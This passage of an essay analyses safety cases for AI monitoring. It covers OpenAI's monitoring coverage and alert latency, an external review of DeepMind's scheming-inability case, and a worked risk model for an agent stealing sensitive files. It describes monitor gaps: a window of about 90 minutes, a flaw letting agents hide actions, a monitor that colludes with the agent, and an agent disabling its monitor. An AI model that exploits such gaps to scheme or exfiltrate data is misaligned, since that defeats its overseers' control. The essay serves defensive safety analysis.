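The random sample also doesn't apply to frontier reinforcement learning runs or internal coding traffic, two of the most important kinds of activity, because both skip the probes and go straight to the model-based reviewer. To estimate what that reviewer misses, OpenAI would need people, or a different kind of monitor, to check a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of internal traffic among its evaluation methods. These audits could supply the estimate if they include enough cleared transcripts.

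### Coverage, independence and time

Monitoring everything is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activity it considered riskiest. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it cannot justify a claim of complete coverage, because the ranking of risks may be wrong. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring "most" deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools. A safety case could therefore claim complete coverage only for internal uses with tools, and it would still need evidence that OpenAI had found them all.

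monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a set of claims that outside evaluators could test from inside a company. They start with whether monitors cover every internal deployment, whether they would detect a rogue one, and whether the monitors can be trusted. Separating trust from ability makes sense because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor that recognises an attack but shares the agent's aims might not report it. Tests with obvious attacks would not rule this out, since such a monitor could report those and stay silent about an attack with a good chance of success.

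A simple logging program has no aims, so this concern hardly applies to the gateway. If the monitor is a language model, the developer could choose one with a different origin from the agent's and have the agent write attacks against the monitor. The agent must also have no control over what the monitor receives. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

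A perfect detector can still be too slow. OpenAI is moving towards checking its highest-priority activity at least every 30 minutes. It also allows up to 30 minutes to alert staff and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have about 90 minutes to act. Once someone gives the order, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The response can be much faster in practice. In the September incident, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But a safety case that depends on responding to every attack has to assume the full 90 minutes, and a program can copy files in seconds.

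For fast attacks, the developer would need to hold each action until the monitor has cleared it, as the gateway does with connections. This would slow the agent down, so developers may want to hold only the actions they could not reverse.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

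*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument using Assurance 2.0, a method that also underlies Adelard's templates. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the argument's clear structure and unusual openness but found serious gaps.

Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A claim about monitoring would have the same problem, because nobody can check a monitor's coverage without knowing which activity the claim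 includes.

Google DeepMind started from the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. This in effect assumes that ordinary oversight has a detection probability of one, or close to it, against anyone less stealthy. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind supported the premise only with a short argument from past experience with employees, without case studies or data.

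They offered two counterexamples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. Still, they are good evidence that ordinary oversight can let through a single harmful change, and a saboteur could make such a change look like a mistake. Knight Capital's losses also occurred in only half of the 90 minutes that OpenAI's targets could allow.

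Barrett and colleagues also wanted the case to state how long it remains valid. It relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are deliberately improving, so the argument could stop being valid with the next model. An argument that monitoring is perfect could also stop being valid as the system changes. If a developer makes one change a week, and each has a 1 per cent chance of opening a gap in the monitoring, the chance of at least one gap within a year is about 41 per cent. Adelard has a separate template for changes, which covers whether each change is adequate, whether engineers implement it correctly, and whether the update process is sound.

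### Designing for safety or testing for it

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many AI safety cases justify a finished system on the grounds that its developer found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests are only one part of the argument for an engine's safety.

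This criticism applies to monitoring. An argument from design, such as "the gateway cannot forward a connection before logging it", could support a claim of perfection, but an argument from testing, such as "we tried many attacks and the monitor caught them", could not. Feakins and colleagues also criticise an AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument linking the two. A developer who presents a 99 per cent flag rate as proof of safe deployment would be making the same mistake.

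OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, partly answers the criticism. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the safety argument would begin during development. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

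The guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, meaning a high detection probability, but don't describe it as perfect. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety argument into separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. For instance, a training method that teaches a model to hide its reasoning would weaken every monitor that reads this reasoning after deployment.

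Outside checks could help connect the stages. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will examine whether a model's reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but complains that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. Because of these limits, the assessors could miss gaps in monitoring coverage, since the employees running an unusual experiment may be the only people who know it is unmonitored.

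### Whether the case should include numbers

Safety researchers disagree about how far a safety case for AI should rely on numbers. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply quantified risks and an analysis of the failures that remain after safeguards, as other industries do. A forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, criticises AI developers for promising to reduce risk to an "acceptable level" without defining it. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a monitor is good enough or whether the developer has relaxed its standard.

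The case against numbers is that they can look more certain than the evidence allows. Combining separate doubts into one figure would require a "calculus of confidence", which Bloomfield and colleagues call a research topic. They expect that the assessor will often have to judge whether the doubts are still significant, and may describe the result only as "adequate". Barrett and colleagues tried a formal method for weighing Google DeepMind's evidence. It made them examine the evidence more closely, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

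Feakins and colleagues cite a more general objection to safety cases. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt worries about how safety cases affect developers' thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A target figure could worsen this effect if staff look for tests that produce that figure.

These objections apply more strongly to a single number for confidence in a whole argument than to a number for one part of it. Another team could repeat a measurement such as "Staff stopped 59 of 59 attacks of these kinds within an hour". The claim "We are 97 per cent confident that the system is safe" combines that measurement with judgements about definitions, coverage and future models, so two careful teams could reach very different figures. A developer can publish the measurement and discuss the other doubts in words. Without the measurement, nobody could test how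 much a decision depends on the monitor.

### Recomputing the risk at different values of p

The hydrogen analysts tested their fire code distances with different detection probabilities, and an AI developer can test its own decisions this way. Suppose a developer is deciding how much access to give a new agent that it wants to use for a year. It wants to prevent the agent from stealing the company's most sensitive files. After reading a random sample of earlier runs, staff estimate that the agent will attempt this twice a year.

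The developer estimates that, if nobody intervenes, an attempt would succeed 1 time in 10,000 from a sealed sandbox, 1 in 200 with filtered internet access, and 1 in 20 with administrator rights as well. It will accept a rate of at most one theft per 1,000 years. In this example, p covers the whole chain from the monitor to the stop command. The developer ran 59 realistic synthetic attacks without warning the reviewers, and staff stopped all of them in time. This supports a p of at least 0.95, with 95 per cent confidence, for attacks of those kinds.

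| Access | Thefts per year at p = 0 | At p = 0.95 | At p = 1 | Lowest p that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed sandbox | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered internet | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Internet and administrator rights | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.99 |

The developer can approve the sandbox even if the monitor detects nothing. Internet access is acceptable only because of the monitor, so that approval depends on how reliable the trial is. Administrator rights exceed the risk limit even at the highest detection probability the trial supports, but an analyst who assumed perfect monitoring would have approved them along with the other two.

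To support the detection probability of 0.99 needed for an agent with administrator rights, the developer would need 299 detections without a miss. The agent should also have those rights during the trial, because it might use them to disable the monitor. The 0.95 in the bottom row is therefore probably too high.

The other inputs need the same scrutiny. If the agent makes 20 attempts a year instead of two, the sandbox no longer meets the limit without monitoring, and internet access requires a p of 0.99. The developer should not estimate the number of attempts from the monitor's alerts, because a monitor that misses more attempts would make the agent look safer. Two alerts would correspond to two attempts if the monitor detects every attempt, but to about 20 if it detects a tenth of them.

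The developer also has to consider what the agent might choose to do. Suppose further trials find that staff stop only 12 of 20 thefts spread over several weeks. If p is 0.60, internet access would lead to 0.004 thefts a year, four times the limit. If the agent could discover this weakness, the developer should use 0.60 for the decision.

If the developer finds no such weakness, it can approve internet access on the condition that p stays at or above 0.90. When it repeats the 59 attacks after an update, the results would still support 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence with one miss, but not with two. The developer can therefore commit in the safety case to withdrawing the agent's internet access if staff miss a second attack.
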